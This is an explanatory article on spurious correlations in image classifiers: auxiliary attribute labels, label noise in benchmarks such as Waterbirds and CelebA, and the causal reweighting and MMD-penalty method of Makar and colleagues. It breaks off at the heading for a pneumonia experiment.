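# Using auxiliary attribute labels to remove spurious correlations, and what happens when the training labels are wrong

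## Spurious correlations, auxiliary labels and label errors

In machine learning, a spurious correlation, or shortcut, is an association between a feature of the input and the correct label that holds in the training data but can change once the model is in use. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can learn to identify the animal from the ground and then fail on a cow in a desert. Some remedies use an auxiliary label that records the misleading feature for each training example, so that training can discourage the model from using it. Research on these remedies has mostly assumed that the labels the model is trained to predict are correct, but in practice some are wrong.

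The standard example in this field is a set of bird photographs that a classifier has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Most of the waterbirds appear against water and most of the landbirds against land. The true class of the bird is the class label, Y. The training data record the observed label, Ỹ, which may differ from Y if someone mislabeled the photograph. The background is the attribute, a feature on which the prediction should not depend (in causal terms, background and species are correlated although neither causes the other). Its recorded value is the auxiliary label, V, a term from *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022). The paper points out that such labels often come as metadata with the training set but are often missing when the model is in use, so the model cannot simply take V as an input.

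Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The benchmark known as Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, constructed to study this problem, has these numbers of training images in each:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, where the spurious correlation does not hold. A rule based only on the background would classify 95% of this training set correctly but get all 240 minority images wrong.

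Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does little to rule that out. It searches for the model f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), ỹᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the recorded answer. The formula does not include the attribute. Researchers measure the model's accuracy in each group and report the lowest value, called the worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from earlier work in which ordinary training on Waterbirds reaches 97.3% accuracy on average and 62.6% in the worst group.

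Both numbers can be true because the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The gap also doesn't show up during training. In the original experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, the model correctly classified 100% of the training images in every group, but only 60.0% of new images from the worst group. It had fitted the few minority examples without learning to recognise others like them. Worst-group accuracy is the more cautious number to report because overall accuracy can't fall below it when the mix of groups changes, as long as the kind of images within each group stays the same.

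### Four datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. The water scenes show an ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough minority images to measure.

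CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The usual task is to predict whether a person's hair is blond, with gender as the attribute. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond, and 1,387 of its 162,770 images show blond men. Jo and colleagues list the accuracy of ordinary training as 94.9% on average and 47.7% in the worst group.

Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the task is to classify each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9). In the version that Jo and colleagues use, 80% of the low digits in the training set are red and 80% of the high ones are green, and the correlation is reversed in the test set. Ordinary training then reaches only 12.9% accuracy on average. The dataset's makers also flip 25% of the class labels at random, so even a perfect classifier of digits would match only 75% of the recorded labels.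 Scores from different papers are hard to compare because versions of the dataset differ. For instance, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) keeps the 25% of flipped labels but varies the strength of the colour correlation from 80:20 to 95:5.

CheXpert is a large clinical dataset of chest X-rays. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses for it an attribute with six values, which combine race (White, Black, other) with gender. With a yes-or-no diagnosis as the label, this would give twelve groups instead of four, with fewer images in the small ones.

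### How much attribute supervision a method needs

Methods differ in which examples need attribute labels. Some need them for every training example. The best known of these is Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest current loss. Others need them only on a small held-out validation set, to choose settings, decide when to stop training, or calculate each training example's weight. Others need no attribute labels. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study of shifts in group proportions, reports separate results for attributes known in training and validation, in validation only, and in neither.

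Group labels in a small held-out set can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, even for a method that doesn't use them in training. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) compiles CelebA results for several methods with and without group labels in the validation set. One of them, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a model, repeats the examples that this model got wrong, and trains again. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1% when users chose its settings with group labels and 40.6% when they chose without them. Without group labels, users can still check which class has the lowest accuracy, but a class average can hide poor accuracy on a small group. The paper's own method hides the parts of each image on which a trained model relies most, then briefly trains the model on what remains. It reached 78.0% with no group labels at all.

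Whether a level of supervision is realistic depends on the application. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which focuses on safety-critical uses with little data, treats prior access to group labels as a common but unrealistic assumption. The Waterbirds validation set is also more balanced than most. It has 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images, while a random sample of the training data of the same size would have about 14. Sagawa and colleagues warned that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier on a skewed set.

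### Kinds of label error

A full description of label errors gives the probability P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x) that an input x of true class i is recorded as class j. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, call the noise instance-dependent when this probability varies with the input, as it would if annotators mislabelled mostly blurred or distant birds. Theoretical analyses usually need a simpler noise model.

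The simplest assumption is symmetric label noise, where every label has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever its class or group. With K classes, the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1; with two, the label simply flips with probability η. Under class-dependent noise, the error rate depends only on the true class. For example, annotators might mistake landbirds for waterbirds more often than the reverse, with each error rate the same on both backgrounds.

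Group-dependent label noise lets the rate vary with the attribute as well, so each true group g has its own rate η_g. An annotator who sees a lake and writes "waterbird" produces this kind of noise, because they mislabel landbirds on water but not landbirds on land. Jo and colleagues study an extreme case in which all errors fall in the minority groups, at rates of up to 60%. These errors barely show in the overall error rate because the minority groups are small. In Waterbirds, mislabelling 60% of the 240 minority images would produce 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set. In CelebA, mislabelling 60% of the blond men would make about 0.5% of the training labels wrong. A spot check that found 3% of labels wrong would reassure most people, even though more than half of the examples that contradict the shortcut could be mislabelled.

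In attribute noise, by contrast, the class label is right but the auxiliary label is wrong, as when someone records a marsh as land. Both kinds of error put the example in the wrong observed group. The observed group is the pair (Ỹ, V) that a training procedure uses, while the true group is (Y, V) with both entries correct. A class label error also teaches the model a wrong answer, which an attribute error does not.

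### How often human labels are wrong

*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites Wei and colleagues for the claim that up to 40% of the labels in real human-annotated image datasets can be incorrect. Wei and colleagues do report that number, but it needs some explanation.

Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are two standard datasets, each with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, and their correct labels were already known. Three workers labeled each CIFAR-10 image, and one worker labeled each CIFAR-100 image. The researchers also collected published estimates for other datasets, including Clothing1M, which has a million images of clothes from the web.

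| Labels | Classes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers | 10 | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 10 | 17–18% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 10 | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker, broad categories | 20 | 25.60% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker, fine categories | 100 | 40.20% |
| Clothing1M | 14 | 38% (estimate) |

The 40% error rate for CIFAR-10 comes from a hard test in which Wei and colleagues deliberately picked a wrong answer whenever one was available, which ordinary labelling projects don't do. The 40% for CIFAR-100 is a real error rate, but each label came from one paid worker choosing among 100 categories for a thumbnail. Neither case is much like deciding whether a bird is a waterbird or whether hair is blond. For routine crowd labels with a handful of classes, 10% to 20% is the better-supported range, and choosing between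 two classes may well be easier.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Wei and colleagues found that human mistakes depend on the individual image and cluster among classes that look alike. In CIFAR-100, workers confused snakes and worms in about 20% of the pictures of each. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a check of the wildlife photographs in ImageNet, found that 12.3% were mislabeled. Some of these errors came from ambiguous class names. In the class "kit fox", a particular species, 92% of the pictures showed the young of other foxes, because "kit" also means a fox cub. Errors like these are far from symmetric, but experimenters most often inject symmetric noise.

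Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some landbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are labeled "waterbird", and attributed the errors to similar species names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three species are affected. They are probably the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee, which a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks as "water". None of them lives on water, but all three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are among the seabirds in the waterbird class. A text search for "tern" would explain the errors, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

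These few errors visibly affect the benchmark. The test set places half of all birds labeled as waterbirds on land, so it contains meadowlarks in forests labeled "waterbird", and a model that correctly answers "landbird" is marked wrong in the very group where accuracy is already low. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO rises from 90.6% to 94.1% with corrected labels. For ordinary training, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured 80.8% after their corrections, compared with 60% in the original paper. That increase is harder to interpret, because they also removed images whose pasted background already contained other birds, and because they compared their own training run with one from another group. Still, part of the well-known gap on Waterbirds may come from the data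 rather than the models.

Remedies for shortcuts are vulnerable to such errors because each group is defined by class and attribute. A landbird on land that is mislabeled as a waterbird is counted as a waterbird on land. It joins the 56 images that matter most for breaking the shortcut and counteracts them by training the model to label a landbird as a waterbird. This raises the question of whether attribute supervision still helps when the class labels are wrong.

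## When a prediction should not depend on an attribute

How much label errors matter depends on why attribute supervision works when the labels are right. A model that ignores the background gives up a clue that is correct for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. Makar and colleagues justify ignoring such clues with a causal argument. They consider predictors whose performance stays the same when the link between class and attribute changes, and prove that, under certain premises, the best of these does not use the attribute.

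### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In the graph of Makar and colleagues, the class Y and the attribute V both influence the input X, since the bird and the scenery determine what the photograph looks like. Y influences X only through a sufficient feature, X*, so the path is Y → X* → X. For Waterbirds, X* would be the appearance of the bird. The attribute has its own arrow, V → X. A dashed double-headed arrow between Y and V represents a correlation in which neither causes the other. This kind of correlation often comes from an unobserved third factor, such as where the data were collected.

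When Y causes X, a model that predicts Y from X infers a cause from its effect. Researchers call this anti-causal prediction. Diagnosing a disease from a scan is anti-causal, because the disease produces the shadows on the image. Predicting whether readers will vote a product review helpful is causal, because readers vote in response to the text.

The graph also makes it possible to say exactly what may change between training and use. If P_s is the training distribution, the possible target distributions P_t form a family 𝒫, whose members all have the form

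P_t(X, X*, Y, V) = P_s(X | X*, V) · P_s(X* | Y) · P_s(Y) · P_t(V | Y).

Only the last factor varies. Waterbirds look the same and make up the same share of the images, but any proportion of them may appear on land.

Holding the class shares, P_s(Y), fixed is a simplification. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues make it in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) because a change in class shares alters a model's expected loss even without a spurious correlation. In practice, the shares often change. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that this causes difficulty in anti-causal tasks. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y | X) is proportional to P(X | Y)P(Y), so the right prediction for the same image depends on how common each class is.

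### Risk invariance and the unconfounded distribution

The risk of a predictor f under a distribution P is its expected loss, R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. A predictor is risk-invariant if its risk is the same for every distribution in 𝒫. Risk invariance alone doesn't make a predictor good, since a model that gives every image a probability of 50% is also risk-invariant. The goal is the optimal risk-invariant predictor, which has the lowest risk among all risk-invariant predictors.

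Makar and colleagues find it using one member of the family, the unconfounded distribution P°. Here P°(V | Y) = P_s(V), so Y and V are independent and both classes have the same mix of backgrounds. If the Waterbirds training set kept its totals but followed P°, it would have about 825 waterbirds on land instead of 56, and 953 landbirds on water instead of 184. The background would then give no information about the bird's class. Labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird would be right for 63% of the images, compared with 77% for labeling every bird a landbird.

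Their Proposition 1 states that the best possible predictor under P° uses only X* and is an optimal risk-invariant predictor for the whole family. The proof is short:

1. Under P° the dashed arrow disappears, and the only remaining connection between Y and the image runs through X*. Given X*, the rest of the image adds nothing, so E[Y | X] = E[Y | X*]. A model that receives only the image can still compute this, provided that some function e recovers X* from X.
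2. The risk of a predictor that uses only X* depends on how X* and Y occur together, which is P(X* | Y)P(Y). Both factors are the same throughout 𝒫, so the risk is too.
3. No predictor has a lower risk than this one under P°. A better risk-invariant predictor would have to beat it everywhere, including under P°, so none exists.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies the second step to text. It proves that a predictor that depends only on the label-relevant content has the same risk across such a family.

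Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested this in a simple experiment in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They added a strip of red or blue noise to MNIST digits, with the colour correlated with the class. A model trained on these images scored 93.7% on images with the same correlation, but 71.7% on images without it, and 38.0% in the worst group. A model trained on balanced data, in which colour and class were independent, scored 88.0% on the uncorrelated images and 83.6% in the worst group.

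Attribute supervision lowers accuracy on data that resemble the original training set, where the shortcut works. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this is unavoidable. Removing the attribute from a model's internal representation has an effect only if ordinary training would have used it, which means that the attribute helps to predict the class in the training data. The removal is harmless only if the attribute does not help at test time. Both conditions can't hold if the training and test data have the same distribution, so attribute supervision relies on the assumption that the correlation will change.

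### Testing the premises

Someone has to identify the shortcut attribute in advance and record it. Makar and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that developers look for possible shortcuts with tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Recording one attribute may not be enough. Schrouff and colleagues added a second marker to their digits, a green cross that correlated with both the class and the noise colour. Balancing on colour alone then left the worst group at 55.5%.

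Tools for finding shortcuts have improved, but they can only establish that a model uses an attribute, not whether it should. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for features that occur too often with one predicted label, then edits each feature out of real examples and tests whether the model's probability for that label falls. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) similarly tests ten classifiers of pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The researchers trained them with increasingly strong correlations between the condition and the view from which the X-ray was taken, then generated versions of the scans with the view changed. As the correlation strengthened, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%. The AUC, an ordinary accuracy measure, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten models and would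 not have revealed the problem.

In medicine, the premise most likely to fail is that neither variable causes the other. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of age and Alzheimer's disease. Older people are at higher risk, so a model that has to ignore signs of age in a brain scan will make worse predictions. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about sex and breast cancer.

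Suppose a disease affects 10% of women and 1% of men, in a population with equal numbers of each. A certain sign on a scan is nine times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones, whatever their sex. By Bayes' theorem, a woman with the sign has a 50% chance of having the disease, and a man has an 8% chance. Under the unconfounded distribution, both sexes have the average prevalence of 5.5%, so the optimal risk-invariant predictor gives both patients a 34% chance, which underestimates the woman's risk and overestimates the man's. These errors bring no benefit if the difference in prevalence is biological, because the shifts the predictor protects against will then never happen.

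Now suppose that the disease is equally common in both sexes, and the difference in the data came from how a hospital selected its records. Then 34% is the right answer for both patients, and 50% and 8% are wrong. The training data could be identical in the two cases, so, as Jones and colleagues stress, no amount of it can show which causal graph is correct. Their rule of thumb is to imagine the model in an unbiased setting and ask whether the link would still be there. If it would, the model should use the attribute, and developers may even need to supply it as an input.

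**Every combination occurs in the data.** If a class y and an attribute value v both occur in the training distribution, the pair (y, v) must occur too. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, a model could learn to label every bird on land a landbird and make no training errors. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, call a model's behaviour on such unseen combinations unlearnable from the data. The Waterbirds dataset barely meets this condition. It has 56 waterbirds on land, while the unconfounded distribution would contain 825, so each one must represent about 15. The most reliable remedy is to collect more examples of the rare combinations.

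**X\* can be recovered from X.** This premise fails when the attribute hides the signs of the class or changes what they look like. Makar and D'Amour consider it plausible for pneumonia and sex, because pneumonia looks much the same on men's and women's X-rays, but not for heart conditions and age, because the same condition produces very different electrocardiograms in children and adults.

Schrouff and colleagues constructed an extreme case by making the noise on their digits blue if either the class or the attribute had the value 1. Red noise then appeared only on digits of class 0, even after balancing, so the colour still helped predict the class. The model scored 90.3% on such data, but got every image in the worst group wrong when the colour no longer depended on the class. A penalty on dependence between prediction and attribute within each class made accuracy on the worst group much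 better. Balancing therefore depends on this premise more than the penalty does.

**The recorded class labels are right.** Makar and colleagues assume this without stating it. Their Y is the true class, and their theory doesn't allow for label errors, although they randomly flipped 1% of each label in their Waterbirds experiments. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) distinguish a patient's true condition from the recorded diagnosis. The accuracy of the records can depend on the attribute, for example when software extracts diagnoses more accurately from reports in one language than in another. The attribute then helps to predict the recorded label even when X* is known.

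They also tested the effect of such errors. In eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained on the result and tested on clean labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the group was relatively hard to recognise from the images (an AUC below 0.9 for a model trained to recognise it). The easier the group was to recognise, the more accuracy fell for its members. A model that can tell the groups apart can learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group. Otherwise it has to use one rule for both groups, learned from labels that are mostly correct. Such errors are therefore likely to be harmful when the attribute is a shortcut like the background of a photograph, which is almost always easy to recognise. Wrong class labels also change the observed groups, so they distort any attempt to reconstruct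 the unconfounded distribution from the records.

### Independent of the attribute, or independent given the class?

"The prediction should not depend on the attribute" can mean two things. Marginal independence, f(X) ⊥ V, known in fairness research as demographic parity, means that predictions have the same distribution for both values of the attribute. Conditional independence, f(X) ⊥ V | Y, known as separation or equalised odds, means that they have the same distribution within each true class. A hospital model with demographic parity would flag equal shares of men and women as ill. A model with separation would flag equal shares of sick men and sick women, and equal shares of healthy men and healthy women, but the overall shares of men and women flagged could differ.

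Veitch and colleagues show that the choice follows from the causal graph. They start from a stricter ideal called counterfactual invariance, which requires that the prediction for an example would have been the same if only its attribute had been different. Ordinary data can't confirm this because each example exists with only one value of the attribute, so they work out which independence condition a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy.

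| How the data arise | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The class produces the input (anti-causal) | f(X) ⊥ V given Y |
| The input produces the class; class and attribute have a common cause | f(X) ⊥ V |
| The input produces the class; the correlation is purely spurious and comes from the selection of examples | f(X) ⊥ V given Y |

In the anti-causal graph, X* and V are connected only through Y. A bird's appearance is related to the background across all images, because waterbirds tend to be on water, but not among waterbirds alone.

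The second row is the opposite case, in which conditioning on the class creates a dependence that was not there before. Suppose a model predicts whether readers vote a review helpful, and the attribute is whether the review is positive. Books get more positive reviews than other products, and people who buy books vote "helpful" more readily. Writing quality may be unrelated to positivity across all reviews, but the two will be related among reviews with helpful votes, because a badly written review that still got votes is probably about a book, and therefore probably positive. Penalizing this dependence would destroy useful information.

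Choosing the wrong penalty can leave a model more sensitive to the attribute. In one anti-causal test, Veitch and colleagues marked common words such as "the" in clothing reviews so that they revealed an artificial attribute, and trained models to predict the review score. Switching the markers changed 1.4% of predictions when the model was trained with a penalty on conditional dependence, and at least 2.8% when the penalty was on marginal dependence. In a second anti-causal test, where the attribute was the sentiment of real reviews, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the attribute. Satisfying the right condition is necessary but not sufficient to stop predictions from depending on the attribute, because a model can satisfy it on average and still react to the attribute in individual cases.

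For the anti-causal graph, Makar and D'Amour connect separation to risk invariance. Let R_vy be the average loss in the group with attribute v and class y. The risk under any distribution in the family is then

R_{P_t}(f) = Σ_y P_s(y) Σ_v P_t(v | y) R_vy.

Separation makes R_0y and R_1y equal for each class, so the way P_t divides the class between the two attribute values does not affect the risk, and the predictor is risk-invariant. Conversely, a predictor is risk-invariant over the whole family only if R_0y = R_1y. This condition is slightly weaker than separation, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of predictions. However, the optimal risk-invariant predictor satisfies separation because it uses only X*. Makar and D'Amour call the relationship a "practical near-equivalence". If the model outputs a class and the loss counts errors, the two properties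 coincide, so a gap in accuracy between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water violates both.

Demographic parity has no such connection to robustness here. Makar and D'Amour illustrate this with chest X-rays from CheXpert, from which they removed many healthy women. In the resulting training set, 30% of patients had pneumonia, and women made up 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. About 79% of the women and 5% of the men therefore had pneumonia, so even a perfect model would violate demographic parity. Petersen and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon showing that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is about 75 percentage points in this case.

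The researchers compared four models on six test sets, in which the correlation between sex and pneumonia ranged from strongly reversed to slightly stronger than in training. The ordinary model did best on data like its training set but got worse quickly as the correlation changed. Models closer to equalised odds had more stable risk, but models closer to demographic parity did not. The model trained for demographic parity learned to use sex in the opposite direction, which can make average predictions for men and women more equal. With only four models and one dataset, this is more an illustration than a test, but the results match the theory.

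Petersen and colleagues also object to separation. A risk score that satisfies it generally can't be well calibrated for each group when prevalence differs, as with the 34% that was wrong for both the woman and the man. And if the sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, a model forced to represent the two groups alike will treat different degrees of illness as the same. Both objections are sound, but they apply where the premises of Makar and colleagues fail. In their graph, differences in prevalence are temporary, and X* has the same distribution in both groups once the class is fixed.

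The choice between the two kinds of independence matters less under the unconfounded distribution. Class and attribute are independent there, so a predictor that uses only X* is independent of V both within each class and overall. Makar and colleagues therefore weight the training examples to approximate P° and then penalise marginal dependence, which is easier to estimate than dependence within each class.

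## Weighting the data and penalising dependence on the attribute

Makar and colleagues weight the training examples to imitate the unconfounded distribution P°. With unlimited data, the weights would be enough. Because data are limited, they also add a penalty that grows when the model's internal representation of an image reveals the attribute.

### The weights

An example with class y and attribute v gets the weight

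u(y, v) = P_s(Y = y) · P_s(V = v) / P_s(Y = y, V = v).

The numerator is the share of the data that this group would have if class and attribute were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and 90% of each class appear on their usual background. Each majority group then makes up 45% of the data and each minority group 5%. If class and background were independent, each group would make up 25%. A majority image therefore gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and a minority image gets 0.25/0.05, or 5.

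Training then minimises the weighted loss. This works because the average loss within a group, R_vy, is the same for every distribution in the family, so the weights only need to correct how much each group counts:

Σ P_s(y, v) · u(y, v) · R_vy = Σ P_s(y) · P_s(v) · R_vy = R_{P°}(f).

The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk under P°, but it has high variance because it depends heavily on a few examples. In the example above, minority images are 10% of the data and carry half of the total weight. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of examples by the average squared weight. The average here is 2.8, so 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. On the original Waterbirds training set, where the weights range from 0.27 to almost 15, the 4,795 images would be equivalent to about 1,200.

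Makar and colleagues assume they know the weights or can estimate them perfectly. They cite earlier work showing that, under mild conditions, sampling error in the weights has little effect on the final model. That result does not cover wrong class labels, which give examples the weight meant for another group.

### The penalty

To define the penalty, Makar and colleagues split the model into two parts, f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ turns the image into a list of numbers, called the representation, and h turns the representation into a prediction. Under P°, the bird's appearance is independent of the background and the best predictor uses only the bird, so that predictor's representations should have the same distribution for images with land and images with water.

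The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far two distributions are from this ideal:

MMD(P_Z, P_Z′) = sup_{ω ∈ Ω} ( E[ω(Z)] − E[ω(Z′)] ).

Here Ω is a set of functions, and the MMD is the largest difference between the two averages that any of them can produce. If the set is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Makar and colleagues use the functions defined by a radial basis function kernel, k_γ, which measures the similarity between two representations. Its value is close to 1 when they are near each other and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth γ.

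The squared MMD is easy to calculate from pairs of images, using a kernel to measure the similarity between their representations. It is the average similarity between two land images, plus the average similarity between two water images, minus twice the average similarity between a land image and a water image. In each average, a pair counts in proportion to the product of its two images' weights. If the representations of land and water images are fully mixed, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

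The full objective is to choose h and φ to minimise

Σᵢ uᵢ · ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²_u(φ₀, φ₁),

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the representations of the training images with each attribute value, the subscript u marks the weighted version, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The weights must be applied to the penalty as well as the loss. Without them, the penalty amounts to demographic parity, which even a perfect model violates when class and attribute are correlated. In the example, 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds, but only 10% of those on land are, so an unweighted penalty pushes the model to distinguish less between waterbirds and landbirds. After weighting, waterbirds make up half of the birds on each background, and the penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy. Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. When class and attribute are correlated, the unweighted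 MMD of the optimal risk-invariant predictor is above zero, so a strict enough limit on the MMD rules that predictor out.

Two settings remain to be chosen: the strength α (10³, 10⁵ or 10⁷ in the experiments) and the bandwidth γ (10, 100 or 1,000). A model can overfit the penalty just as it can overfit the labels, so that its representations look independent of the attribute on the training images but not on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore choose the settings in two steps:

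1. They calculate the weighted MMD of each candidate model on five separate parts of the validation data and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. They discard every model with a p-value below 0.05.
2. Among the models that remain, they pick the one with the best weighted performance on the validation data.

This requires no data from the target distribution, but the first step is a fairly weak filter. A test on five numbers can easily miss a small dependence, and a model whose MMD varies a lot between the five parts is more likely to pass.

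### What the theory guarantees

A developer can observe the weighted loss on the training data, R̂ᵘ(f), but wants to know the risk on some target distribution, R_{P_t}(f). Makar and colleagues split the difference in two:

R_{P_t}(f) − R̂ᵘ(f) = [R_{P_t}(f) − R_{P°}(f)] + [R_{P°}(f) − R̂ᵘ(f)].

The first bracket is the structural gap, the extra risk when the link between class and attribute changes. The second is the learning gap, which arises because the training set is finite. A smaller MMD helps reduce both gaps.

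For the structural gap, their Proposition 2 states that if the MMD under P° is at most τ, then R_{P_t}(f) < R_{P°}(f) + 2τ for every target distribution in the family. The two distributions differ only in how each class is divided between the attribute values, so the gap equals

Σ_y β_y · P(y) · (R_0y − R_1y),

where β_y is the change in the share of class y that has attribute value 0. This change lies between −1 and 1. A small MMD forces the losses R_0y and R_1y to be similar, so each of the two classes can add at most τ. With τ = 0.05, for example, the logistic loss could rise by no more than 0.1, whatever happens to the backgrounds. (A model that gives every image a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.)

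The proof assumes that the class is an exact function of the representation and that Ω contains certain functions built from the loss. The first assumption is strong, and recorded labels with random errors violate it because nothing in the image determines which labels are wrong.

Makar and colleagues analyse the learning gap only for linear models, in which φ(x) = wᵀx for a list of coefficients w. Let Δ be the difference between the average land image and the average water image under P°. The MMD takes its maximum over a set of functions that includes wᵀx, so |wᵀΔ| ≤ τ. The part of w that points along Δ, written w_Δ, therefore satisfies ‖w_Δ‖ ≤ τ/‖Δ‖ (Proposition 4). The penalty thus limits how much weight the model can put on the difference between the backgrounds, and the limit is tighter when the backgrounds differ more.

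Proposition 5 turns this into a statement about sample size. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the models in a class can fit labels chosen by coin toss. Less flexible classes generalise better from the same amount of data. Suppose an ordinary L2 penalty limits the size of w to A, and let B_Δ and B_rest be the largest sizes of an image along Δ and in all other directions. The upper bounds on the complexity are then

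- A · √(B_rest² + B_Δ²) / √n with the L2 penalty alone,
- (A · B_rest + τ · B_Δ/‖Δ‖) / √n with the MMD penalty added.

If images vary three times as much along Δ as in the other directions and τ is zero, the first bound is √10 times the second. Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the L2 penalty alone would need ten times as many images to reach the same bound. The restriction also does not reduce accuracy under P°, because the optimal risk-invariant predictor has an MMD of zero and so stays in the class. The corresponding bound for weighted data grows with the complexity and with the largest weight, so the MMD penalty can offset some of the variance from the weights by reducing the complexity.

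These comparisons are between upper bounds for linear models, and an upper bound can be far above the true value. They explain why the penalty might help most when the attribute is conspicuous, like an image's background, but they do not show that it does in the deep networks Makar and colleagues used in their experiments.

### The bird experiments

For the first experiment, Makar and colleagues made their own version of Waterbirds, with gulls as the waterbirds and warblers as the landbirds. They trained a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new data splits and new combinations of birds and backgrounds. The training backgrounds were independent of the class in one setting and matched it 90% of the time in the other. They tested each model on test sets where the correlation between background and class ranged from reversed to at least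 as strong as in training.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random waterbird higher than a random landbird. Guessing gives 0.5.

With independent backgrounds, every method was stable across the test sets, as the theory predicts. The models with the MMD penalty scored highest, so the penalty helped even when there was no shortcut to remove. With the 90% correlation, combining weighting with the penalty did best, with the largest lead where the test data differed most from the training data. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting with ordinary L2 regularisation did best.

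Makar and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Weighting the penalty and the loss during training helped most, and the two-step choice of settings added a smaller improvement. Without any weights, the model was fairly robust but performed poorly, which fits their argument about bias.

A penalty on the MMD within each class enforces separation, the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived for this causal graph, and it needs no weights. It still did worse than the weighted penalty. Makar and colleagues suspect that this is because networks process their training data in small batches. If a batch has 16 images and one class makes up 10% of the data, the penalty for that class is computed from about two images. In a follow-up test with different batch sizes, the within-class penalty was far less accurate at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more at every size.

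The backgrounds in the main experiment were unusually clear. Many of the original water scenes show a small pond that mostly reflects the trees around it, so Makar and colleagues hand-picked 200 land scenes and 300 water scenes and generated thousands of variants from them. When they repeated the experiment with all the original scenes, the penalty's advantage disappeared in the uncorrelated setting but remained in the correlated one.

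The experiment flipped 1% of the labels at random, a rate far below the error rate of routine crowd labels. It tested no other rate, so it can't show how performance changes as the number of errors grows.

### The pneumonia experiment

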